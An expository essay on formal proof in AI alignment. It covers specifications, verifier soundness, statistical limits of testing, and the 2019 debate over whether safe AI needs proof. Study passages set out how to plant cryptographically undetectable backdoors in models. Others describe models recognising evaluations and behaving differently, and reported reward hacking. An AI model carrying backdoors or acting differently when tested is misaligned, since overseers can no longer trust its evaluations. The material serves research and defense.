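# Formal Proof in AI Alignment: What It Can Guarantee and at Which Stages It Helps Most

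## What a proof about an AI system establishes

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems behave as the people who build and use them intend. Most of the evidence about any particular system comes from testing, in which researchers give it inputs, check the outputs, and fix what went wrong. Formal verification, which is older than modern AI, is another way to gain confidence in a system. An engineer describes the system in mathematics, states a property it should have, and proves, usually with a computer's help, that the description has that property. Chip designers do this routinely, and programmers have done it for compilers and the cores of operating systems.

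Some alignment researchers want proof-level guarantees for powerful AI, because tests can miss failures that are rare, hidden or deliberately provoked. A proof-level guarantee is assurance that a system has a stated property, based on a mathematical proof from explicit assumptions. The term, now the usual one, comes from a 2019 exchange between alignment researchers.

A guarantee based on a formal proof has four parts: the statement proved, the assumptions, the proof itself, and the match between the mathematical description and the system that runs. Any one of these can fail even when the other three are sound. A sorting program is a simple example.

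### A sorting program

Suppose a program should sort a list of ten 32-bit whole numbers into increasing order. There are 2³²⁰ such lists, or about 2 × 10⁹⁶. A machine that tried a billion billion of them every second would need more than 10⁷⁰ years to finish. Testers therefore try a selection, and the program can still fail on a list they left out.

A proof about a sorting program covers every input list because it is based on the program's instructions, not on individual outputs. But someone must first write a specification, a precise mathematical statement of what the system must or must not do. An obvious attempt is "for every input, the output is in increasing order, with ties allowed". A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list meets this specification, since an empty list has no two elements out of order. The proof would be valid even though the program is useless. If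 the specification instead requires only that the output contain the same elements as the input, a program that returns the list unchanged meets it.

So the statement needs both conditions. *Week 9*, a set of course notes for the proof language Lean, writes it roughly like this:

> For every list *xs*, sort(*xs*) is in order **and** sort(*xs*) is a permutation of *xs*.

A permutation has the same elements, each the same number of times, in any order. Course material from Pomona College defines a sorting algorithm by the same two conditions.

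The notes go on to prove that insertion sort meets the specification. Insertion sort leaves an empty list alone. Given a longer list, it sets the first number aside, sorts the rest, and then puts the number back in front of the first element that is at least as large, or at the end if there is none. The proof uses two small results: inserting a number this way into an ordered list keeps the list ordered, and inserting adds that number without losing any others. The proof then proceeds by induction on the length of the list. Insertion sort handles the empty list correctly, and if it correctly sorts every list of some length, the two results show that it also correctly sorts every list one element longer. It therefore works for lists of every length. The argument takes well under a hundred lines and covers the 2³²⁰ lists of ten numbers along with all the longer ones.

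### The assumptions and the running system

The numbers in that theorem have no upper limit, but those in most running programs do. *Extra, Extra* (Bloch, 2006) describes a bug this difference caused in binary search, which finds a value in an ordered list by repeatedly halving the range. Jon Bentley's book *Programming Pearls* had presented a version with a proof of correctness, and Bentley had also tested it. One line computes the midpoint as (low + high) / 2. On a list of about a billion elements or more, that sum can exceed 2³¹ − 1, the largest value an ordinary integer variable can hold. It then wraps round to a negative number, and the program looks for an element outside the list. Bloch had written the same line into Java's standard library, where it remained for about nine years before it broke someone's program. Merge sort, a common sorting method, had the same bug. Bentley's reasoning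 was correct for mathematical whole numbers, but it did not account for the limited range of the machine's integers.

*What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) formalizes this gap by distinguishing an abstract guarantee, which concerns a model, from an operational guarantee, which concerns the real system in its surroundings. If the model has a property, and the assumptions hold for a particular deployment, then the real system has that property too. One of the paper's examples, which matters a great deal for AI, is the assumption of no distribution shift, meaning that the inputs a system meets in use follow the same statistical pattern as the data used to train and calibrate it. When that assumption fails, the theorem is still true, but nobody can rely on it for the deployed system.

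Li and colleagues count the match between model and system among the assumptions. It deserves a separate name because reviewers can question an assumption that is written down, and a mismatch like Bloch's overflow usually isn't. Such omissions are common with learned components. Li and colleagues collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers on computer-controlled physical systems and found that authors rarely state what they assume about neural networks.

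seL4 is an operating-system kernel, the innermost layer of software on a machine, and its developers have proved it correct down to the code. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* carefully lists what the proof takes for granted: that the hardware works, that about 340 lines of hand-written low-level code (in the version for ARM processors) are right, that about 1,200 more lines start the kernel up properly, and that no device with direct access to memory overwrites the kernel. These assumptions are less damaging than they may sound, because a sceptic can examine a few small, specific things instead of many thousands of lines of code.

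In a newer case, ten AI agents wrote a version of zlib, a widely used compression library, and proved in Lean that compressing any input under a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. In April 2026 a programmer had another AI agent attack the library with fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of mangled inputs. The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that the agent found no memory faults in the verified code over 105 million runs. The agent did crash the part that reads archive files, about which nobody had proved anything. It also found a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program needs and every such proof assumes is correct. This was only one library and one weekend of attacks, but the result was clear. The proof held where it applied, and the faults came from what the proved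 statement left out and from a false assumption.

Some gaps lie between the model and the world. On October 5, 1960, an American early-warning station in Greenland reported a large Soviet missile attack because the Moon had risen and was reflecting the radar. *The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) uses the incident to argue that a correctness proof relates a program to a model, and that no theory relates the model to the world. A proof about the 1960 software would not have helped, since the designers' model did not include the Moon. Smith's conclusion that "verification" is the wrong word for such proofs seems too harsh, given how many ordinary bugs they exclude, but his point about models stands. It is also a good reason to keep testing systems in the field, even when they have been proved correct.

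### Verifiers and proof checkers

A verifier is a program or procedure that checks whether a system meets its specification. Many verifiers can return "true", "false" or "unknown". A verifier is sound if it never approves a system that violates the specification, and complete if it approves every system that meets it. Soundness matters more for safety, because an unsound verifier can approve a dangerous system, while an incomplete one only fails to approve some acceptable systems. Neither property is very useful without the other. For example, a verifier that always returns "unknown" is sound, but it never approves any system.

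Verifiers are often made incomplete so that they run faster. *FAME* (2026), a paper on explaining the outputs of neural networks, describes the usual mechanism. The verifier computes a range guaranteed to contain every possible output of the network, rather than the exact set of outputs. If every value in the range is acceptable, the property is proved. If the range is so loose that it includes unacceptable values the network would never produce, the verifier returns "unknown" even though the property is true.

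A verifier is sound only relative to a description of the system. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, examined verifiers that are sound for the mathematical definition of a network, which uses exact arithmetic. Deployed networks round their numbers, so the order of additions can change the result. In a common 64-bit number format, with rounding downwards, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ comes to 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 comes to 1. Szász and colleagues built networks that detect such differences between computing environments and change their behaviour accordingly. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable. A coding error can also make a verifier unsound even when its method is sound in theory, as *SoundnessBench* (2024) points out.

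A proof checker is a small program that confirms each step of a formal proof but does not have to find the proof. In Lean, the tools that search for proofs can be elaborate and even buggy without doing harm, because a minimal core, the kernel, checks whatever they produce. The kernel can have bugs too. An August 2026 release of Lean (2026) fixed flaws that let a specially crafted file prove a falsehood. OpenAI's internal models had generated some of the attacks, and one bogus proof also got past a second, independently written checker. An honest mathematician is unlikely to stumble on such a flaw, but for proofs from a source that might be trying to cheat, Lean's manual recommends running several independent kernels.

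The same manual warns that Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that it is the statement someone intended. Any checker would accept the program that returns an empty list if the specification required only ordered output.

### Kinds of guarantee

A proof that covers every input is the strongest kind of assurance, but often nobody can produce one. The weakest alternative is a record of tests. The table lists the kinds of assurance in order of strength, using the sorting program as the example.

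| Kind | What it establishes | For a sorting program |
|---|---|---|
| Universal | The property holds for every input in a stated range | Every list comes out correctly sorted |
| Bounded probability | By proof, the chance of a violation is at most some stated number | A program that makes random choices gets the order wrong at most once in a billion runs on average |
| Asymptotic | By proof, the result approaches the desired one as data or computing time grows without limit | A program that keeps correcting itself gets ever closer to the right order, with no deadline |
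| Statistical | A random sample of tests supports a limit on the failure rate, at some level of confidence | No failures on 10,000 random lists, so failures are probably rare on lists drawn the same way |
| Tested cases only | The inputs that somebody tried gave acceptable results | These 500 lists came out sorted |

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) calls for AI systems to come with a world model, a safety specification and a verifier, and it grades verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10. Ad-hoc testing is at level 1, and more systematic and automated testing fills the levels up to 5. Levels 6 and 7 require a search that would cover every possible input if it ran forever. Level 8 adds a formula for how much the search has covered after a finite time. Level 9 requires a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, including a proof that the probability is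 zero, and level 10 adds a proof short enough for people to read and check. Dalrymple and colleagues hold that strong guarantees need level 8 or higher.

The ranking is reasonable, with one reservation about the middle. An asymptotic guarantee with no rate gives no information about any particular finite run, so ten thousand well-chosen random tests could easily be more useful for a system due for use next month. The ranking also applies only to guarantees of the same property, since a modest statistical result about something that matters is worth more than a universal proof of something trivial.

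### Written code and trained models

Insertion sort is easy to reason about partly because a person wrote each line for a purpose, and the proof can follow the lines. The induction covers the empty list and then a longer one, just as the program does. A trained model, by contrast, is a neural network, a long chain of multiplications, additions and other simple operations, whose behaviour comes from learned numerical weights, often billions of them, rather than written rules. A training procedure adjusts the weights repeatedly to improve a score, which for a language model at first mostly measures how well it predicts the next piece of text. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, stress that developers do not engineer such systems line by line to a specification, and that they discover what a model can do only after training it.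 The network is still an exactly defined mathematical function, so it is possible in principle to prove theorems about it. But a prover usually lacks a specification, since nobody has defined mathematically what makes an answer to an arbitrary question harmless. The network also has no intermediate steps with a known purpose, like "insert this number in its place", from which to build the proof.

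Finished weights are not the only place to look for a proof, however. Research and development offer six stages at which somebody could seek one:

1. Theory: researchers prove theorems about idealised agents, mathematical stand-ins for AI systems that need not correspond to any existing program.
2. Specification: they turn an informal wish such as "do no harm" into a precise statement, and prove that it has the consequences they want.
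3. Training design: they prove that a method of training or supervising a model would lead to good behaviour if certain conditions held.
4. The trained model: they take one network with its weights fixed and prove something about its outputs.
5. The surrounding software: they prove that the ordinary code around a model, such as the code that limits which files it can open, does its job whatever the model outputs.
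6. Handing work to AI: they let AI systems do research or write programs and require a machine-checked proof with the result, so that nobody has to take the AI's word for it.

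## How much confidence testing can give

How much a proof adds at any of these stages depends on how much confidence testing could have given without it. For a simple kind of test, we can use statistics to calculate that confidence exactly.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails each test with the same unknown probability *p*, and the result of one test has no influence on the next. The chance that it passes *n* tests in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is large, a clean record would take a lot of luck, and statisticians usually draw the line at 5%. The largest failure rate that is still plausible after *n* passes is then the one for which

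> (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. This result, called the rule of three, means that after *n* independent tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. A sorting program that handles 10,000 random lists correctly could still fail on as many as 3 lists in 10,000.

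The 95% is the method's confidence level, which means that if the true failure rate were above 3/*n*, a tester would see no failures in *n* tests less than 5% of the time. Raising the confidence to 99% replaces the 3 with 4.6, so establishing the same bound takes only about 1.5 times as many tests, whereas a bound ten times lower takes ten times as many.

### One failure in a billion hours

For a system that runs continuously, testing is measured in hours of operation instead of number of tests. The American aviation regulator's target for catastrophic failures is fewer than one in a billion flight-hours. A tester would need about three billion hours, or some 342,000 years, without such a failure to support that figure. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, cites the target but warns that it is only an analogy for AI, which has no comparable accident statistics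 and no settled list of ways to fail.

Two 1993 papers made this argument about software that lives depend on. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A tester with one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see it fail once. Testing ten thousand copies at once would cut the wait to 114 years, but testers could rarely afford more than ten copies of such expensive systems.

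Copies of a language model are much cheaper than copies of a flight computer, and a million of them could complete three billion hours of testing in about four months. The number of hours is therefore less of an obstacle for AI than it was for aircraft. It is harder to make those hours resemble real use and to judge whether each output was acceptable.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what someone with no prior opinion should believe after watching a system run for *t₀* hours without a failure. In their model, the probability that it runs for a further *t* hours without one is

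> *t₀* / (*t₀* + *t*)

When *t* equals *t₀*, this is one half. A system that has worked perfectly for 1,000 hours has an even chance of lasting another 1,000, and it would need a billion hours of perfect operation to have an even chance of lasting another billion. An observer could start with a good opinion of the system, perhaps because of its careful design. But if the goal is an even chance of lasting a million hours and the test lasts only a thousand, Littlewood and Strigini show that the observer must essentially have believed the conclusion beforehand, so the test adds very little.

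Advocates of proof want to use it to fill this gap. Littlewood and Strigini were doubtful, partly because a formal description can differ from the real product. They thought proofs might one day give "practically complete" assurance for small, well-understood problems, but in 1993 they knew of no such problem. The seL4 kernel is now a good candidate.

One shortcut engineers have tried is to record how the failure rate drops as programmers remove bugs, fit a curve, and extend it. Butler and Finelli did this with data on a program whose failure rate had fallen below 0.08% of inputs after six fixes. On the extended curve, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years to show up. Testing finds the bugs that cause frequent failures first and leaves those that cause rare ones. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems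 in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

Another shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two or more fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But different versions tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs, and joint failures were much more common than they would have been if failures were independent. Testing also can't quickly establish independence in a very reliable system. If joint failures occurred once in ten million hours, a century of testing would probably not reveal any.

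Dalrymple and colleagues similarly suggest having several different AI models watch for malicious inputs. If the models fail independently, the chance that all of them miss an input is the product of their individual failure rates. Models trained on much the same text seem unlikely to fail independently.

### Where testing works well

Testing works very well for failures that are common enough to count, even though some advocates of proof argue that relying on testing alone leads to catastrophe. After about 100 independent failures, for example, the estimated failure rate is usually within 20% of the true rate.

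For example, the driverless taxi company Waymo has published analyses of tens of millions of miles in which its cars had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Over that many miles, such a large difference is very unlikely to be luck. A proof about the software could not have shown this, because nobody has an adequate mathematical description of city traffic.

Road miles provide less information about rarer events. If a fleet drove 30 million miles without a certain type of crash, the rule of three would still put the 95% upper bound on that crash's rate at about one in 10 million miles.

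Testing can also support very strong claims about systems that seldom have to act. Testing a system that receives ten inputs a second to Butler and Finelli's target takes 1.14 million years. If a system receives only one input a month, and a tester can try a new input on it every tenth of a second, testing to the same target takes 16 days.

### When the inputs change or an adversary chooses them

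All these calculations assume no distribution shift between the tests and real use. Suppose a model fails on every input of one type, which makes up a millionth of the test inputs. Ten thousand random tests have a 99% chance of missing it, in which case the tester will report a failure rate of at most 3 in 10,000. If that type later makes up a hundredth of the inputs in real use, the failure rate will be more than 30 times the reported bound.

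A system can also change the conditions it operates in. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of people who drive more aggressively around driverless cars once they are used to them, which could invalidate a safety estimate based on earlier miles. They expect powerful AI to create many unprecedented situations.

An adversary makes the average failure rate almost irrelevant. If one prompt in a billion gets past a chatbot's safeguards, random tests will probably never include it, but an attacker who finds it can send it every time and tell others. Dalrymple and colleagues note that testers examined ChatGPT for several months, yet users got round its safety measures within a day of its release. Companies therefore also use red-teaming, in which people deliberately search for failures before attackers do. Red-teaming is well worth doing, but it has no equivalent of the rule of three. If one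 team finds no failure in the time it has, a more skilled team still might.

### Models that recognise a test

Testing also assumes that a system behaves in the test as it would in use. This is doubtful for language models, because they can often recognise a test.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell evaluations from real use. It used 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, such as public chat logs and coding sessions. Each model read a transcript and answered up to five closed questions about it, for example whether it probably came from a benchmark or from ordinary use. The researchers chose the questions separately for each model, because a question that works well with one can do no better than chance with another. A transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to an evaluation.

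The main figure is the probability that a randomly chosen evaluation gets a higher score than a randomly chosen piece of real use, with ties counting as half. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect recognition would give 1. Results ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. In each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model tested did best, so models released since are probably better still.

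Writing style affects the scores, since all the judges tended to classify transcripts written by Claude models as real use. The method also depends on models answering honestly. Its main limitation is that it shows what a model can do when asked, which may differ from what the model notices or acts on unprompted.

Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested, and *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments on both sides. Schoen and colleagues (2025) found that adding or removing written reasoning about being in a test changed how often models took covert actions. Knecht and colleagues (2026) made similar edits in models with downloadable weights and found at most small effects on their answers. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*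 (2026) cites studies that link spontaneous remarks about being in a test to more refusals and inflated safety scores. One outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model made such remarks so often, according to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026).

If a model behaves differently when it recognises that it is being tested, more tests of the same kind will tighten the bound on how often it fails in tests, but not on how often it fails in deployment.

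### Backdoors that no efficient test finds

More realistic tests might solve that problem. But *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that no efficient test of a model's outputs is good enough in the worst case.

In one example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. A dishonest company can plant a backdoor, a hidden way to change the model's decision on any application by altering the application slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount. The method for planting the backdoor uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign any message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot forge one.

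1. The company builds the public checking procedure into the network, next to the original model.
2. The network treats one part of each application as a message and another small part as a possible signature.
3. If the signature is valid, the network reverses the original model's decision. Otherwise it leaves the decision alone.
4. The company uses its secret key to sign any application it wants the bank to approve.

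The bank's test applications will practically never contain a valid signature. Without the secret key, no efficient algorithm can find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. An algorithm is efficient in this sense if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. This result assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, but much of modern cryptography depends on it.

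Someone who inspected the network's weights might notice the signature checker. A second construction avoids this for some simple networks with a single hidden layer. The company runs the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers the procedure uses. The numbers still look random but contain a hidden pattern, so adding a secret vector to any input reverses the network's decision. In the main version, distinguishing the resulting network from an honestly trained one, even with all the weights and training data, would be as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe are infeasible to solve. However, anyone who sees an input before and after the change can work out the secret vector, and Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether the backdoor would still work after the further training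 that most networks go through.

The second construction is a problem for verifiers too. Suppose an efficient and sound verifier could approve honestly trained networks of this type as robust, meaning that no slight change to an input alters the decision. Because it is sound, it would never approve the backdoored networks, so it would distinguish them from the honest ones, which the theorem rules out. An efficient and sound verifier can therefore approve almost none of the honest networks.

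One way around this is to give the verifier more than the finished network. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client could supply the random numbers for training and require a proof that the company followed the training procedure. They also analyse a defence that adds random noise to each input and averages the model's outputs. This defence blocks input changes much smaller than the noise, but an attacker who can make larger changes can still defeat it.

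An attacker can plant these backdoors only by controlling the weights or the randomness of training. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that an attacker who can only mislabel training data gets no such protection. The model has to learn from labelled examples which inputs should trigger the backdoor, so a defender with as many examples could run the same training and learn the rule too. But the defender needs examples of the trigger, and there may not be any before an attack.

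These theorems mean that good test results are weak evidence about a model when there is reason to distrust its trainer. They do not imply that ordinary training produces undetectable failures by accident.

### What better testing can recover

If the developer is honest, better tests can restore a good deal of confidence. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) took real conversations with an earlier model, removed everything after a randomly chosen user message, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Because the prompts come from real users, they match real use much more closely than invented tests do, and the new model showed signs of suspecting a test about as rarely as in real use.

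The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. The predicted rates of misbehaviour were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than simply assuming no change from the previous model for only 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The worst prediction was for "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking, which means scoring well in training by a route the developers did not intend. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2.

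Williams and colleagues estimated that they could detect a new kind of misbehaviour only if it occurred at a rate of at least about 0.003%, or 3 in 100,000. By the rule of three, finding no misbehaviour in 100,000 samples would give the same figure as an upper bound on its rate. A behaviour just below that rate would still occur almost 30,000 times in a billion conversations.

Testers have to extrapolate to estimate how often rarer failures occur. A language model generates each piece of text by sampling at random from probabilities that its developer can read. A tester can therefore estimate the chance that a prompt leads to a specific harmful answer, even if that answer never appears. Suppose the highest such chance is one in a million among 1,000 prompts, one in 100,000 among 10,000 prompts, and one in 10,000 among 100,000 prompts. If the trend continues, the highest chance among ten million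 prompts, a hundred times as many as the tester tried, should be about one in a hundred.

Extrapolation's weak point is its assumption that the trend continues. Butler and Finelli saw little reason to expect a statistical model that is accurate at moderate failure rates to stay accurate at very low ones, and checking would require the same tests that are infeasible to run. Extrapolation seems most trustworthy when the rare failures are extreme versions of common ones. It would miss a signature backdoor, because ordinary prompts would show no trend towards it. Failures like that are one reason some researchers hope to estimate rare behaviour from a network's internal structure instead.

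## The dispute over whether safe AI requires proof

There are ways to gain confidence in an AI system besides testing and proof, so the limits of testing do not settle whether powerful AI needs proof. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), which proposes training AI systems on users' evaluations of outcomes, lists five ways to gain confidence: design choices, testing, interpretability (working out what a network's internal computations do), formal verification and theoretical guarantees.

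Some researchers seemed to think that only the mathematical methods would do. In August 2019 Rohin Shah, then a PhD student at Berkeley, asked about this on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers. Shah distinguished two claims:

- The normative claim is that building powerful AI before having a proof that it will be beneficial would be irresponsible, given how bad extinction is and how plausible it is that AI could cause it.
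- The empirical claim is that if people run a powerful AI without something like a proof that running it will be beneficial, catastrophe is nearly inevitable.

Shah was unsure about the normative claim and rejected the empirical one. Someone can easily hold the first without the second. Many people would call it irresponsible to take a 1% chance of killing eight billion people, an expected loss of 80 million lives, even though those deaths would be far from inevitable. Shah had met people who agreed with the empirical claim but, after more discussion, turned out to hold only the normative one.

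In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, an interview from the same month, Shah put the chance that advanced AI would not cause extinction by working against humans at very roughly 90%, even with no further effort from people who focus on the long-term future. That estimate contradicts the empirical claim, but the remaining chance of extinction, about 10%, is a strong reason to accept the normative one.

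Shah thought the normative claim made little practical difference because, whatever alignment researchers concluded, somebody would deploy advanced AI with less confidence than anyone would like. So most of the exchange was about the empirical claim.

### Loopholes and strong optimisation

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, accepted the empirical claim. He argued that a powerful AI will probably optimise something, meaning it chooses actions that push some quantity as high as possible. By Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good guide to a goal once someone optimises it hard enough. Wentworth compared such an AI to a genie that grants wishes exactly as worded. A genie cleverer than its master will find loopholes in the wording that the master's few tests miss.

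Another participant gave the example of an AI built to maximise the number of smiles detected by a network trained to recognise smiling faces. In the laboratory, the most the AI can do is make the scientists smile, so it seems to work. With more power, it could detect more smiles by filling the world with cameras pointed at pictures of smiles.

Shah asked whether it would help if the AI learned its goal instead of having a fixed one. Wentworth thought it wouldn't, because the AI would still need some measure of what it was supposed to learn. An AI told to find out what makes people happy needs a stand-in for happiness to learn from, and that stand-in can have loopholes too.

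Shah mainly replied that tests can examine more than inputs and outputs. Researchers could study which actions would best serve the goal if the AI had much more power, or look inside the AI to see whether it checks if it can get away with deceiving people. This depends on interpretability tools that did not exist in 2019. But anyone who thinks only proof will work must argue that nobody can develop such tools or that they would not be enough. Shah also doubted that advanced AI would be an open-ended optimiser, since people are intelligent and most of them are not open-ended optimisers.

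Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of AI, thought this doubt only hid the problem. She argued that a safe AI must be capable enough to stop other people's dangerous AI projects, and that any system able to do that must in some sense plan far ahead. Shah replied that current systems didn't look like long-term planners and that he expected future systems to be similar to current ones. His answer is much less convincing now, because developers build models specifically to carry out long tasks with little supervision.

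Wentworth's argument is a good reason to worry about what a strong optimiser is optimising, but a weaker reason to want proof, because a proof can be flawless even if it proves the wrong property. For example, someone could correctly prove that an AI maximises detected smiles, or that a sorting program's output is in order when the program just returns an empty list.

### Whether anyone can define "beneficial"

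Proving that running an AI will be beneficial requires a definition of "beneficial." Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI risk, argued that writing this definition is itself informal and error-prone, and that the only way to trust the result is to have many competent people look for flaws and find none. They could instead examine the AI's design directly and prove or test narrower properties, such as that an AI can rewrite its own code without changing its goals. With enough effort that might give similar confidence, so Dai thought the empirical claim made little sense as worded.

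Dai saw one advantage in formalising. A definition is much smaller than a whole AI design, so there is less to check. But a proof might take a lot of research, and designing an AI so that a proof is possible could make it less capable than its competitors. Dai thought it was too early to say which approach was better.

Abram Demski, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), agreed that nobody should expect a direct proof that an AI will do good. He wanted proofs of supporting claims, such as limits on certain kinds of error. Ideally, a few assumptions, each very likely to be true, would together rule out a catastrophe. If each of five assumptions has a 99% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is at least 95%. With fifty such assumptions, it could be as low as 50%, so keeping the number small matters.

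Learning theory, the mathematics of generalising from examples, offers a simple case of an error bound. Suppose a training procedure picks one rule from *N* candidates, and the rule is right on all *n* randomly drawn training examples. Then, with 95% confidence, its error rate on new examples from the same source is at most about

> (ln *N* + 3) / *n*

For a million candidates and 10,000 examples, this is about 0.17%. For a single candidate, ln *N* is zero and the formula becomes the rule of three. For a network with a billion 16-bit weights, ln *N* is about 11 billion, and the formula gives no useful bound unless there are more examples than that. Mathematicians have found tighter bounds for some networks, but bounds of this kind still assume no distribution shift, the assumption that worries Demski most.

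Shah and Wentworth disagreed about whether the important concepts have exact definitions. Shah thought that "deception", "want" and "aligned" do not, although people can reliably identify clear cases of each. Someone who watches Bob talk to Alice can often tell whether Bob is manipulating her, but proving that Bob will never manipulate anyone seems impossible. Testing only requires judging particular cases, so Shah expected tests to be much easier than proofs.

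Wentworth replied that nobody proves a sorting program correct by going through every list, and that the insight that makes the algorithm work usually makes the proof work too. He thought researchers lacked basic insights into what alignment is. With those insights, he thought, a team of experts could reliably produce the proofs in a year or two, writing the AI so that it passed the check by construction.

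A specification need not capture a concept exactly if it can forbid a wider and simpler class of behaviour. "Never deceive the user" has no agreed definition, but "never report that a test passed unless the log records a pass" is close to a formal specification. This rule doesn't cover most forms of deception, and it may forbid a few honest reports, such as when the log is missing. Shah is probably right about deception in general, but it may still be possible to prove that a system avoids some specific forms of it.

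### Early warnings

Shah rejected the empirical claim mainly because he expected smaller failures with the same underlying cause to come before any failure big enough to threaten humanity. He thought researchers would notice these smaller failures, work out what had gone wrong and fix it. He expected the disagreement to be about whether researchers would fix the cause or only cover up the symptom.

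Demski disagreed that such warnings could be relied on. He thought AI behaviour might change abruptly around the human level of general intelligence, when a system becomes able to understand its own training. An AI whose goal differs slightly from the intended one can look well aligned while it is weak, then fail once it is clever enough to exploit the difference. Demski said he could see how trial and error might work if someone could show that every serious problem would first appear in a survivable form, but he had seen no such argument.

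Shah answered that people had already seen milder versions of this, such as recommendation systems that maximize clicks at the expense of what users want, and would know to look for it. Any AI that worked against people would also have had to learn that doing so was worthwhile, and researchers could notice that. Demski asked how anyone could be confident enough in this to rely on it. Shah agreed that he could not get above 99% confidence this way. He didn't need to, since a moderately reliable warning system is enough to refute the "nearly inevitable" claim, though it would not satisfy someone who holds the normative claim.

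Kosoy argued that without a mathematical model, nobody knows how to extrapolate from experiments on present systems to much more intelligent ones. By the time those exist, she argued, it will probably be too late to experiment. A scale model of a bridge illustrates the problem. If the real bridge is ten times as long, wide and thick as the model, it weighs 1,000 times as much, but its supports have only 100 times the cross-section, so the stress from its own weight is ten times as great. Someone who tested the model and knew no mechanics could easily conclude that the bridge would stand.

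Kosoy wanted researchers to develop a mathematical theory of AI and a model of the particular system, so that they could prove the system safe within that model. Experiments, neuroscience and physics would supply the model's assumptions, and ideally a further proof would connect the theorem to the running code. Shah called this very optimistic but admitted he had no strong argument against it. Nobody yet has a theory of AI comparable to the mechanics that engineers apply to bridges.

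### Bridges, rockets and medicines

Shah also argued that ordinary engineers get most of their confidence from long and expensive tests, such as wind tunnels for rockets and crash tests for cars. Wentworth knew of no branch of engineering that works that way. He argued that engineers start from the principles that govern a design, then test it to catch simple mistakes, such as mixed-up units, or a phenomenon they have overlooked. They also add safety factors, typically making a beam about twice as strong as it needs to be, but in AI nobody knows which quantity to double.

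Wentworth is mostly right about bridges. Engineers don't build many copies of a bridge to measure how often it fails, so before it opens, their confidence has to come from mechanics and tests of the materials. But theory can leave things out. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State collapsed in November 1940, four months after it opened, in a wind of about 40 miles an hour. Its designers had allowed for the steady push of much stronger winds but had not understood how moving air could make the deck twist. Engineers now test models of long bridges in wind tunnels.

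Rockets depend more on testing. SpaceX lost its first three Falcon 1 rockets before the fourth reached orbit in 2008, and it could learn this way because nobody was on board. The first Ariane 5 launch, in 1996, showed the risk of reasoning without tests. Its engineers reused guidance software from Ariane 4, where they had correctly judged that a certain value would fit into 16 bits. Ariane 5 gained sideways speed faster, so the value overflowed and the rocket broke up about 40 seconds after launch. Simulating Ariane 5's flight path would have exposed the fault.

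Medicine fits Wentworth's picture even less well. Doctors have treated bipolar disorder with lithium for decades without fully understanding how it works, and they trust it because of trials and long experience. Trained models seem more like medicines than bridges, since developers find out what a model does largely by trying it.

None of these fields relies on formal proof for its physical products, so the comparison supports the need for understanding more than the need for proof. This was close to Wentworth's considered view. He thought that the proofs themselves would do little to make an AI safe, but that their absence matters because people who cannot prove anything about a system probably don't understand it well enough to predict what it will do. A MIRI staff member similarly described formal proof as mostly a means to technical insight. This argument would be much weaker if AI systems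 produced proofs that no person understood.

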